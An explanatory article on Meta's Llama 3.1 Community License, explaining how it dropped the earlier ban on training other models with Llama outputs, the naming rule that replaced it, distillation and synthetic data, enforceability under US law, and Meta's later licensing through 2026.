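# Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License and the Permission to Train Other Models on Llama Outputs

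## What the license said before July 2024 and what changed

The Llama 3.1 Community License is the contract under which Meta distributes its Llama 3.1 large language models. Meta published the license and the models together on 23 July 2024. In the licenses for the two previous generations, Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta had prohibited developers from using the models or their outputs to improve other large language models. It dropped that ban in the 3.1 license. Developers may now train a separate model on text that Llama produced, but if they release that model, its name must begin with "Llama".

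Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as for the largest Llama 2. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), described the model as competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's own measurements roughly support this. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the 405B model scored 96.8, against 96.1 for GPT-4o and 96.4 for Claude. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, it scored 51.1, behind GPT-4o at 53.6 and Claude at 59.4.

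The model has open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them after accepting the license and giving Meta contact details. The license is not open source, although Meta used that phrase throughout its launch post. The Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that its definition allows no restrictions on fields of use, while Meta rules out several, such as the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta lists these in an Acceptable Use Policy that forms part of the license. Meta itself describes its terms as "a bespoke commercial license" on its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page.

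### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers want the outputs of a strong model because good training text is scarce. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes between having a model write documents from scratch and having it rephrase existing web pages.

The benefit of synthetic text depends on the mixture. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, with larger amounts of training data, a blend of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text brought a model to the same prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone gave no speed-up, and textbook-style synthetic text alone made results worse in many subject areas. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better pre-training data, so the 405B model may offer little over the 8B model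 for bulk text. A large model is more clearly useful later in training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Meta used the 405B model at that stage to improve its 8B and 70B models.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) set out the classic form, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

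At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 7 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The teacher's text will usually contain only "Canberra". A student that trains on the probabilities also learns that "Sydney" is the most likely mistake and that most other words are very unlikely.

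The usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is a divergence between the two distributions, summed over the positions in a text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{\tau}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v}q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p_\theta$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens both distributions, so the teacher's less likely tokens get more weight.

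A developer who has only the teacher's text does not know $q$. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the target then becomes a probability of 1 on the token the teacher sampled and 0 on all others. Only one term of the sum remains at each position, $-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, which is the loss used in ordinary fine-tuning. With enough samples of the same context, training on the text would give the same result as training on $q$, since "Sydney" would appear in about 7 percent of them. But a training set rarely repeats a context often enough, which is why *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full distribution as the richer signal.

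Open weights let outsiders distill a model by matching its token probabilities as well as by training on its text. A company that sells access to a proprietary model may return only the generated text, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that probability matching can then fail because there are no probabilities to match. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and record the full probability distribution at every token. This takes serious equipment for a model with 405 billion parameters, although Meta also reduced the numerical precision from 16 to 8 bits so that the model would run on a single server node. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also had open weights, so their users had the technical means for both kinds of distillation, but they did not have permission to use them for most purposes.

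### The training ban in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta restricted outputs from the start. The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first LLaMA models of early 2023, allowed developers to use the software only for non-commercial research and also barred commercial use of "any data produced by the Software". The *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, dated 18 July 2023 (Meta, 2023), allowed commercial use and replaced the earlier restriction with a narrower one. Clause 1.b.v prohibited using the Llama Materials (the models, code and documentation that Meta distributes), or "any output or results" of them, "to improve any other large language model".

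Meta exempted "Llama 2 or derivative works thereof" in brackets. A developer could therefore have Llama 2 write practice dialogues and fine-tune Llama 2 on them, but could not use the same dialogues to train another company's language model. The license does not define "improve", which is a broad word. It plainly covers training on Llama's text and, read literally, also covers having Llama sort or score another language model's training data.

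Fortune (2023) reported on the clause the day the model was released. Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the magazine he thought Meta had studied the competition and wanted a little control over who used the model and for what.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 with the same clause, changing only the model's name. The exemption now covered "Meta Llama 3 or derivative works thereof", so the clause, read literally, barred developers from using Llama 3 outputs to improve even a Llama 2 model. The license also added a rule that anyone who used the Llama Materials to make or improve an AI model, and then distributed that model, had to begin its name with "Llama 3". Because of the training ban, the naming rule could apply to little except modified versions of Llama 3 and models that were not large language models.

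Competitors had similar terms. In November 2023, the chip maker NVIDIA issued a license for its own language models that barred users from using the models or their output "to develop or improve any other large language model". NVIDIA's exception was much wider than Meta's. It covered "Derivative Models", which the company defined to include models that developers had distilled from its own, or trained on synthetic data from them, to perform similarly. Developers could therefore distill a student model, but it stayed under NVIDIA's license, which required a paid subscription for production use. Meta had no such definition. Its FAQ now treats a model trained on a synthetic Llama dataset as different from a derivative work, and on that reading the exemption in clause 1.b.v would not have covered such a model.

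### From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, clause by clause

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell marked up the new license against the old one in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, the day after the release. Diffchecker's *3.1 vs 3* shows 63 removals and 52 additions, but most are changes to names and punctuation, and few are substantive.

| Clause | Llama 3, 18 April 2024 | Llama 3.1, 23 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
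| 1.b.i, products and services | Duties apply if the product "uses" Llama Materials | Duties apply if the product "contains" them |
| 1.b.i, notice to display | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" |
| 1.b.i, what triggers the naming rule | Making or improving an AI model with the Llama Materials | The same, or doing so with "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials" |
| 1.b.i, required start of the name | "Llama 3" | "Llama" |
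| 1.b.v, training ban | Present | Deleted |
| 5(a), trademark license | Covers "Llama 3" | Covers "Llama" |

In the Llama 3 license, the naming rule applied only to use of the Llama Materials, and section 1 mentioned outputs only in the training ban. Meta deleted the ban and extended the naming rule to outputs in the same revision, replacing a prohibition with an attribution requirement.

The switch from "uses" to "contains" favors developers. A model trained on Llama's text arguably "uses" Llama but contains no part of it, so its developer no longer has to display "Built with Llama", though the naming rule still applies. Mitchell read the change as a tightening of the language on when a project has to carry Meta's branding. He also noticed that "Meta" had been dropped before "Llama" throughout, and guessed that the company wanted the name to suggest a community more than a vendor. The trademark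 clause had to change to match the naming rule, because otherwise developers would have been required to use a name they had no license to use.

Many other terms stayed the same. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users on the release date still needed a separate license from Meta, and licensees still lost their license if they sued Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringed their intellectual property.

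### A permission by omission

Meta permitted developers to train other models on Llama's outputs by deleting the earlier ban, without adding an explicit permission to the 3.1 license. The grant of rights in clause 1.a is the same as in Llama 3. It covers using, copying, changing and distributing the Llama Materials, which Meta defines without mentioning outputs. Running the model is a licensed use, and no remaining clause bars training another model on the result. The naming rule supports this reading, since Meta would have no reason to regulate the name of a model trained on Llama outputs if it still forbade the training.

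Meta also stated the permission explicitly outside the license, which gives developers something firmer to cite than a missing clause. In the model card on its *Llama 3.1 8B* page, which describes all three sizes, Meta lists synthetic data generation and distillation as ways to improve other models and adds that the license "allows for these use cases". Because the card doesn't limit distillation to text, the permission appears to cover training on token probabilities as well. In its FAQ, Meta says that from Llama 3.1 onward, developers may use outputs to improve other language models if they give the correct attribution.

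In the same FAQ answer, Meta writes that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restrict the use of outputs to train "another AI model (LLM or otherwise)", but clause 1.b.v of those licenses named only large language models. The difference matters for models like the classifier described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. To prepare training data for Llama 3.1, Meta had Llama 2 judge the quality of web documents, then used the judgments to train a classifier built on DistilRoberta, a small language model. If an outside developer had built such a classifier to sort customer mail, the clause would arguably have allowed it, but the FAQ's version would not. If the developer had then used the classifier to select training text for a rival to Llama, the clause would have applied too, because Llama's outputs would have helped to improve another large language model. The difference still matters to anyone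 working with the older models, because each generation has its own license and Meta's deletion of the clause from the Llama 3.1 license did not change the earlier ones.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) also omit the ban and keep the 3.1 naming rule unchanged. Meta's FAQ confirms the same permission, on the same condition, for Llama 3.3.

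## How to train a model on Llama 3.1 outputs within the license

### Checks before generating data

A developer should first establish which version of Llama generated the training data, because the permission starts with Llama 3.1 and the older ban still covers text from Llama 2 and Llama 3. If a dataset mixes answers from Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, only the Llama 3.1 answers are safe to use for another language model, and they can be separated only if someone recorded the version for each example. Meta now directs people looking for Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which has its own license with the same permission.

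The next step is to check eligibility. Under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company has no rights without separate permission if its products, including those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2024, the calendar month before the release. Meta can refuse permission at its own discretion. Because the date is fixed, a company that passed 700 million users in 2025 keeps its rights to Llama 3.1. It would have to count again for each later version. For example, Meta measures the threshold for Llama 3.2 at that model's release in September 2024.

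Location matters only for some later models. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the license for multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and from companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 3.1 handles only text, so a French company can train another model on its outputs. An American company may have developers in its EU office work with the multimodal models, but an EU-based affiliate may not take part.

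A developer who rents access to the 405B model from a cloud company must also follow that company's terms, which could forbid training on outputs even though Meta allows it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects clauses of this kind that AI companies apply to their own models. Microsoft, for example, barred users from using its AI services, or data from them, to create or improve any other AI service. A developer should check whether the host's terms for Llama include a similar clause.

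The prompts also have to comply with the Acceptable Use Policy. Meta prohibits using Llama 3.1 to generate malware and makes no exception for defensive research, so a developer could not have it write malicious code to train a malware detector. The policy also forbids presenting Llama's outputs as human-written, which applies to published synthetic datasets. Researchers and others can ask Meta to permit a prohibited use, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

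### Duties on release

A developer's duties depend on whether the model contains Llama weights, whether Llama or its outputs were used to make it, and whether anyone outside the developer's organization can use it. The table applies the license and Meta's FAQ to three examples.

| Example | Name begins with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" | Copy of the license | Notice file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on answers from the 405B model and released | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
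| New 3B model, trained from scratch on a million answers from the 405B model and released | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same 3B model, kept in-house | No | No | No | No |

The fine-tuned 8B model contains Llama weights, so all four duties apply. The notice is a short text file with Meta's copyright line. Meta requires it only in "copies of the Llama Materials", and a developer could argue that a fine-tuned model is no longer a copy, but the file is easy to include. The words "Built with Llama" must be prominent. Meta accepts them in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article.

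The 3B model was trained on Llama's outputs but contains none of its weights. Meta's FAQ covers almost the same case, in which a developer uses the 405B model to create pre-training data. The developer complies by naming the new model "Llama Xxxx" and doesn't need to include "Built with Llama". Since Meta requires a copy of its license only with things that contain Llama Materials, the developer of the 3B model can release it under different terms, including a standard open-source license.

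A developer who keeps the 3B model in-house can call it anything, because the naming rule covers only a model that is "distributed or made available". It is less clear whether the rule applies when customers use the model through a chatbot or an API. Meta's FAQ mentions only distribution, but "made available" plausibly includes this kind of access. The rule applies to the model's name, not the product's, so a company could run a model called Llama-Support-3B behind an assistant with a different name.

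Meta lets developers use the "Llama" trademark only to comply with the naming rule, and they must follow Meta's brand guidelines. The license therefore gives them no right to use the name for a model made without Llama or its outputs.

### Hard cases for the naming rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes another company's base model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, on answers from Llama 3.1 405B. The naming rule applies because the developer used Llama outputs to "fine tune" an AI model, regardless of who built the base model. The license also sets no minimum share, so the fine-tuned model's name must begin with "Llama" even if only one percent of the fine-tuning data came from Llama.

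The base model's license also applies, and its naming terms may conflict with Meta's. A developer could not comply with both licenses if each required the model's name to begin with a different word. The Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 naming terms are compatible. A developer who fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on Llama 3.1 text must begin the new model's name with "Llama 3", which satisfies both licenses.

One prominent model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, does not follow the rule because its name begins with "DeepSeek", though crediting Llama in the name arguably serves the rule's purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, after fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on text from its own R1 model. The rule applies because DeepSeek used Llama's weights rather than its outputs. Some developers dislike the requirement itself. In *llama3.1 license restrictions*, a discussion on Hugging Face,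 a user complained to Meta that the attribution and naming clause had remained after heated debate over Llama 3.

Developers also use Llama to filter or grade training data that people or other models wrote, so the finished model may not be trained on any of Llama's text. Read literally, the naming rule still applies, because a quality score is one of the "outputs or results" of Llama and the developer uses it to improve a model. Meta's FAQ gives no example of this use. A cautious developer would follow the rule here too, although it would be odd for a model trained entirely on human writing to carry Llama's name.

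The naming rule is weakest when someone trains on a synthetic dataset that another person generated. Someone accepts the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing the Llama Materials, and Meta's definition of those materials does not include outputs. A person who only downloads a file of Llama's answers has therefore not accepted the license. Henderson and Lemley make the general point that a contract binds only its parties, so a competitor can train on outputs that a user has posted online. The license also does not require the person who publishes the dataset to pass the naming rule on.

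However, many recipients will have already accepted the license for another reason, such as running Llama 3.1 themselves. They have promised to follow the naming rule when using "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials", and the clause does not limit this to outputs they generated. Two companies could therefore train on the same file, but only one would have to put "Llama" in its model's name.

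### What Meta could enforce

If a licensee ignored the naming rule, Meta could sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley consider both claims doubtful under US law.

Open licenses usually get their force from copyright. Someone who copies software without meeting the license conditions has no permission to copy it, and so infringes. This works only if the licensor holds a copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably have none in their models' outputs, because the US Copyright Office requires a human author. They think the same is likely true of model weights, because engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers.

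One counterargument is that copyright protects object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from source code that a human wrote, while nobody writes the weights in any form. They add that weights are functional, and copyright does not protect a method of operation. The small programs that run a model are more likely to qualify for copyright, but developers can easily replace them.

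A contract claim has a stronger basis, since people who download Llama from Meta click to accept the terms. But federal copyright law can preempt, or override, a state-law contract claim that would recreate copyright in material that Congress left free. Courts disagree about how far this preemption extends. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a website's contract claim that Google had copied its song-lyric transcriptions, because the claim amounted to control over copying.

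Meta chose California law and California courts for Llama disputes. A federal judge there ruled in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) that the social network X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts that X did not own. Henderson and Lemley include required naming schemes among the terms open to this kind of challenge. But their argument is stronger against the old training ban, because the judge objected to X shutting others out of public material, and the naming rule shuts nobody out and only requires a word in a name.

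Even if Meta won, it might gain little. Under section 6 of the license, Meta may terminate the agreement after a breach, and the developer must then delete and stop using the Llama Materials. This would threaten the fine-tuned 8B model, which contains Llama weights, but the developer could apparently keep the 3B model, which contains none. The naming rule is not among the clauses that survive termination, so ending the agreement might also free the developer from following it in future. To win damages, Meta would have to show what the missing word had cost it.

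Trade secret law is another possible route. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that this law can cover distillation where copyright cannot, because liability depends on how a developer acquired the outputs. It seems unlikely to help Meta, which lets the public download the weights.

Meta would also have trouble discovering a breach. It says in its FAQ that it cannot see what people put into or get out of the models they download, so it would often depend on developers to disclose where their data came from. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no model maker that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. Meta did send takedown requests in 2023 to websites hosting unofficial copies of the first LLaMA, but gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

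### How often developers drop license terms

The available data suggest that many developers lose track of model licenses, which makes weak enforcement matter more. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the license labels of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub for Python programs that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude programs that only named a model in a comment, they analyzed the structure of the code for signs that it ran the model. This left 136,375 repositories, or software projects, whose licenses they compared with those of the models.

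The study found license conflicts in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project, or 35.5 percent. In 85 percent of these conflicts, the model had a machine-learning license, often with restrictions on use, while the project had a permissive software license. Only 0.4 percent of projects using models with machine-learning licenses kept a license of that type.

These figures probably overstate how often developers break the terms. A programmer who puts a permissive license on some code has not necessarily relicensed the model that the code downloads. The rate also depends heavily on how a conflict is defined. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Union, the rate fell to 3.2 percent, and to 1.1 percent with a table from an earlier academic study. They say their own table is more accurate because it accounts for the terms of machine-learning licenses.

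*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) looked at how licenses change as developers build new models from existing ones, a case closer to the fine-tuned 8B example. When licenses changed, they usually went from commercial ones, including Llama's, to permissive and copyleft ones. Neither study measured compliance with the naming rule for models trained only on outputs. That would be much harder, because such a model might contain no trace of Llama that a researcher could look up.

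### Whether the Acceptable Use Policy follows the outputs

Meta prohibits using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Its FAQ gives the example of an electric company that wants help managing a city's power grid. Could the company instead use the 3B model, which was trained on Llama's answers but contains no Llama weights?

The text suggests that it could. Meta's license requires a developer's "use of the Llama Materials" to follow the policy, which lists prohibited uses of "Llama 3.1." Meta defines Llama 3.1 as the models and software that it distributes, which do not include a separately trained student. Henderson and Lemley support this reading with their broader argument that terms of service do not "run with" a model's output. On that view, an electric company that never accepted Meta's license would have no duty to follow the policy when it runs the student.

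Two items in the policy give some support to the opposite reading because they mention outputs. One forbids generating content that violates other people's rights, including through Llama-based products. The other forbids passing outputs off as human-written. But these items cover what people do with Llama's own text or with products that use Llama. They do not extend every restriction to a model trained on that text.

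Under the policy, the developer's purpose when generating the data matters more than what the student eventually does. The policy prohibits assisting in the development of dangerous activities, "including use of Llama 3.1 related to" operating critical infrastructure. A developer who asks the 405B model for a million answers about grid control to build a model that will run a grid is arguably already using Llama for a prohibited purpose. Making a general-purpose student is not a prohibited use, even if an electric company later adopts the model.

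Meta could have settled the point in the license. OpenMDW, a permissive license for AI models, does so by freeing outputs from any restrictions imposed by the model's provider, according to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge*.

### The dispute over "open source"

The remaining restrictions are also why two organizations that defend software freedom reject Meta's license. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that people can run, study, change and share, reviewed the Llama 3.1 license in January 2025. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes the foundation's advice that "you should not use it, nor any software released under it". The foundation objected that Meta was claiming powers that only elected governments should exercise, by passing laws. In its view, fraud and harassment should be illegal, but a software company should not decide what people may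 use its software for.

Meta comes closest to answering in its FAQ, where it says the license balances open access with protections against misuse. This defends the restrictions as responsible but does not address who should set them. Henderson and Lemley's view is closer to the foundation's, although they recognize that model makers would lose a tool against harmful uses. They would rather have statutes separate good uses of AI from bad ones than leave this to "private fiat".

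The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source, agreed with the foundation's assessment. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI repeated its objection to limits on fields of use and said that the Llama 3 licenses also discriminate against some users. The 700-million-user threshold and the Acceptable Use Policy support these objections. The OSI also complained that newer versions exclude "any persons in the European Union", which is too broad. Meta applies that exclusion only to multimodal models and lets people in the EU use products that contain them. Llama 3.1 has no such exclusion.

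In its FAQ, Meta answers the question "Are Llama models open source?" only by describing its license as a "bespoke commercial license," without saying yes or no.

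## Why Meta dropped the ban

### What Meta said in 2024

Meta explained the change in two sentences of its launch post, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the same day. Meta said it had changed the license so that developers could use Llama's outputs "to improve other models for the first time", and that it expected new work on synthetic data and distillation to follow. It did not explain why it had refused this permission when it released Llama 3 three months earlier.

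Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader case in an open letter published with the release, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that organizations need models of different sizes and want to distill their own. He said Meta could help them without hurting its business because it did not make its money by selling access to models. Meta would also gain if many other companies built on Llama, because a standard benefits from a wide ecosystem.

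Zuckerberg also discussed China in the letter, arguing that closing American models would not keep them from rival states, which are good at espionage and could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He said startups, universities and small businesses would miss out instead. Nathan Lambert, who had commented on the Llama 2 clause in 2023, quoted the passage in Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy*.

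Only the argument about distillation directly concerns outputs. The others are reasons to publish the weights, which Meta had already done with Llama 2 and Llama 3 while keeping the ban. Meta did not depend on selling access to its models in 2023 either, so its business model may explain why it could drop the ban without threatening its revenue, but not why it did so in July 2024.

Joe Spisak, who led the Llama product team, gave a fuller account two days after the launch, in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. He called the license change "a big discussion" that had taken many meetings with Zuckerberg. He said developers had long complained that they could not use the outputs of closed models, or could do so only "slightly unscrupulously". Meta wanted Llama 3.1 to offer something new and to achieve "maximal adoption", which meant removing "artificial barriers". Meta's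 own Llama 3 license had contained a similar restriction, though Spisak presented the complaint as one about closed models.

The interviewers also asked for the main argument against releasing models openly. Spisak answered that Meta would be giving its technology to competitors, but said the company was moving too fast to worry much about it.

### A teacher too large for most developers to run

Meta also had a practical reason to drop the ban. Ragavan Srinivasan, a vice president at Meta, told VentureBeat that "the best way to think about the 405B model is as a teacher model". He said developers might not deploy it directly, but could distill it into smaller models for specific tasks. Spisak said Meta had always planned to use the 405B model this way, as it did for its own 8B and 70B models.

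The 405B model was expensive for everyday work. At launch, according to Interconnects, cloud companies charged $3 to $9 per million input tokens and $3 to $15 per million output tokens, similar to the price of GPT-4o. That was at least twenty times the input price and five times the output price of OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.15 and $0.60. Developers could run the 405B model themselves, but even at reduced precision it needs a server with eight high-end graphics processors, while the 8B model fits on one.

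A developer who uses the 405B model as a teacher pays for its answers once and, after training, pays only to run the student. A million answers of 500 tokens each total 500 million output tokens, which would cost $1,500 to $7,500 at the launch prices, plus the cost of the prompts.

Zuckerberg made the same argument in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said "the whole value" of a model like Behemoth, the largest planned version of Llama 4, was that people could distill it into something they would want to run. He estimated that a distilled model could keep 90 to 95 percent of the original's intelligence at a tenth of the size, but cited no measurements.

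This practical reason explains the timing well, since Meta had no 405B model to offer in April 2024, but it does not fully explain the change. The old clause exempted Llama and its derivatives, so Meta could have kept the ban and let developers use the 405B model to train the 8B model. The ban would have stopped only those who wanted to train a new language model from scratch or improve another company's. Spisak's remarks about adoption apply to these developers too, and Zuckerberg described one such case to Patel, in which a developer could distill Llama together with a model that was better at coding and get a student model better than either for the developer's purpose.

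### Motives that outsiders inferred

Lambert thought Meta wanted the Llama brand to reach as much of the open ecosystem as possible. He thought the Llama 3 terms made no sense, because Meta was trying to spread the name while blocking synthetic data, one of the main ways to do so. Meta extended the naming rule to outputs in the same revision that removed the ban, which is the best evidence for this motive. Spisak's wish for "Llama everywhere" also fits, although he was talking about use of the model rather than its name.

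Meta gives a plainer justification in its FAQ, which is that "Llama" belongs in the new model's name because the developer used a Llama model to make it. When Patel asked Zuckerberg whether the license should be less onerous, and mentioned the naming rule, Zuckerberg defended only the requirement that very large companies negotiate with Meta. The branding motive is therefore a well-supported inference, but Meta has not confirmed it. The naming rule's effect would also have been limited if, as Lambert expected, most companies that built on open models kept the results private, where the rule does not apply.

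The evidence that Meta wanted to stand apart from closed competitors is more direct, because Spisak named their restrictions as a problem Meta wanted to solve. According to *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all bar customers from using outputs to build competing models. Anthropic defends its ban by arguing that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safety controls, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how people use them. It also argues that customers would be using its investment to build direct competitors.

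The commercial argument had little force for Meta in 2024, when it sold no access to Llama. The safety argument did apply, but Meta had already given up much of its control by publishing the weights. Anyone who wanted a Llama model without safeguards could remove them by fine-tuning and didn't need to train a new model on its outputs.

Lambert also suspected a more aggressive strategy, which economists call commoditizing the complement. A company benefits when the products that people use alongside its own become cheap. Meta earns its money from services such as Instagram and WhatsApp, so cheap AI models would help it while hurting companies that sell models. Spisak agreed with much of this reasoning, telling Sequoia Capital that models were becoming a commodity and that the value for Meta lay in its products. But Lambert's explanation of Meta's intent is conjecture, because Spisak did not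 say that Meta had changed the license to weaken its rivals, and the same strategy would have given Meta a reason to drop the ban in 2023.

Another possible reason is that bans on using outputs were not working. Lambert wrote that people in the early open fine-tuning projects had come to accept training on OpenAI's outputs, although OpenAI's terms forbade it. Many companies trained on those outputs, and he knew of only one, the Chinese company ByteDance, that had faced consequences. Henderson and Lemley likewise found that users "regularly and repeatedly" violate AI companies' terms. If Llama users did the same, the ban mainly held back developers who took licenses seriously.

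But no one at Meta gave this reason, and the evidence mostly concerns other companies' terms. Meta also replaced the ban with a naming rule that it cannot easily police. That rule is at least easy to follow, and Lambert expected most companies that released models to comply because avoiding a name change was not worth the legal risk. He thought community pushback was the likely cause of the new terms. Spisak partly supported this view when he said Meta had talked to researchers and companies about what they wanted.

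### How Meta licensed its later models

Meta's later conduct offers a test of these explanations. In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg warned that other companies might be releasing open models only to compete with Meta, and might stop if Meta did. He compared them to Android, which started as open source and became more closed over time. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta itself would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing new safety concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (Fortune, 2025).

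In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama* described this as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. Meta then began selling developers access to its models through an API, with the models running on Meta's computers.

Meta brought back the ban on training in the terms for its Meta Model API. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, has copies dated 8 July and 5 August 2026. In both, Meta prohibits customers from using outputs to "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" an AI model that competes with Meta's models or services, unless Meta agrees in writing. Customers also may not systematically collect outputs to build training datasets for competing models, though they may use outputs to evaluate their own systems. In the August version, Meta extended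 the ban to people who help others do any of this, and to competing products that are not AI models.

Unlike the ban in the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses, which named only large language models, this one covers every kind of AI model but applies only to competitors. A bank could probably train a model to sort its own mail. If customers choose Meta's discounted service, Meta may train its own models on their prompts and the outputs they receive, a right it denies to competing developers.

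The new terms support the business-model argument in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter. Meta let developers train competing models when it was giving Llama away, and prohibited this when it started charging for access.

Meta did not take the same approach with all of its new models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the closed Muse Spark, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not restrict how developers use the model's outputs or what they name models trained on them.

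Meta had published Llama 3.1 as a teacher that developers could use to train their own students, but with Glimmer it published only a student and kept the teacher closed. Giving up the naming rule also suggests that the brand had become less important to Meta, or that the drawbacks of insisting on it had become too great. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta would reconsider its license if good alternatives appeared and the terms put developers off. By August 2026 there were close competitors. In scores that Hugging Face published, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B beat Glimmer 60.7 to 51.7 on the coding test TerminalBench 2.1 but lost 62.5 to 75.5 on MCP Atlas, a test of using software tools.

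On 15 October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta says the new model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. A large open model in 2026 was therefore more practical to use directly, and less dependent on distillation, than the 405B model had been. This time Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License instead of the Apache license, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

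### Zuckerberg's defense of distillation in 2026

On the day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay defending distillation as a general principle. He wrote it during a dispute in the United States over Chinese companies that distill closed American models. He argued that the country needs to lead in open models, but that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign developers do. He asked the US government to rethink its policies on distillation and training data. He wrote that all AI models derive from human knowledge, and that the law should protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

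This is hard to reconcile with the API terms that Meta had updated five days earlier, which forbid competitors from learning from outputs they have paid to observe. Zuckerberg may have been objecting only to government restrictions, on the view that companies should remain free to set conditions in their contracts, but he did not make this distinction in the essay.

Meta's 2024 change to the Llama license let other developers learn from its model, while the policy he proposed in 2026 would help Meta learn from other companies' models. The technology newsletter Platformer criticized the proposal in *Superintelligence is a dragon*, arguing that legal protection for distillation would let Meta "draft off the innovations of the frontier labs". The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of those labs.

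The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that critics already doubted Meta had embraced openness out of principle. They said it had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field by offering free access to a powerful model. The criticism was plausible again in 2026 because Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune. A company that is behind loses relatively little when others copy its models and can gain much by copying the leaders' models.

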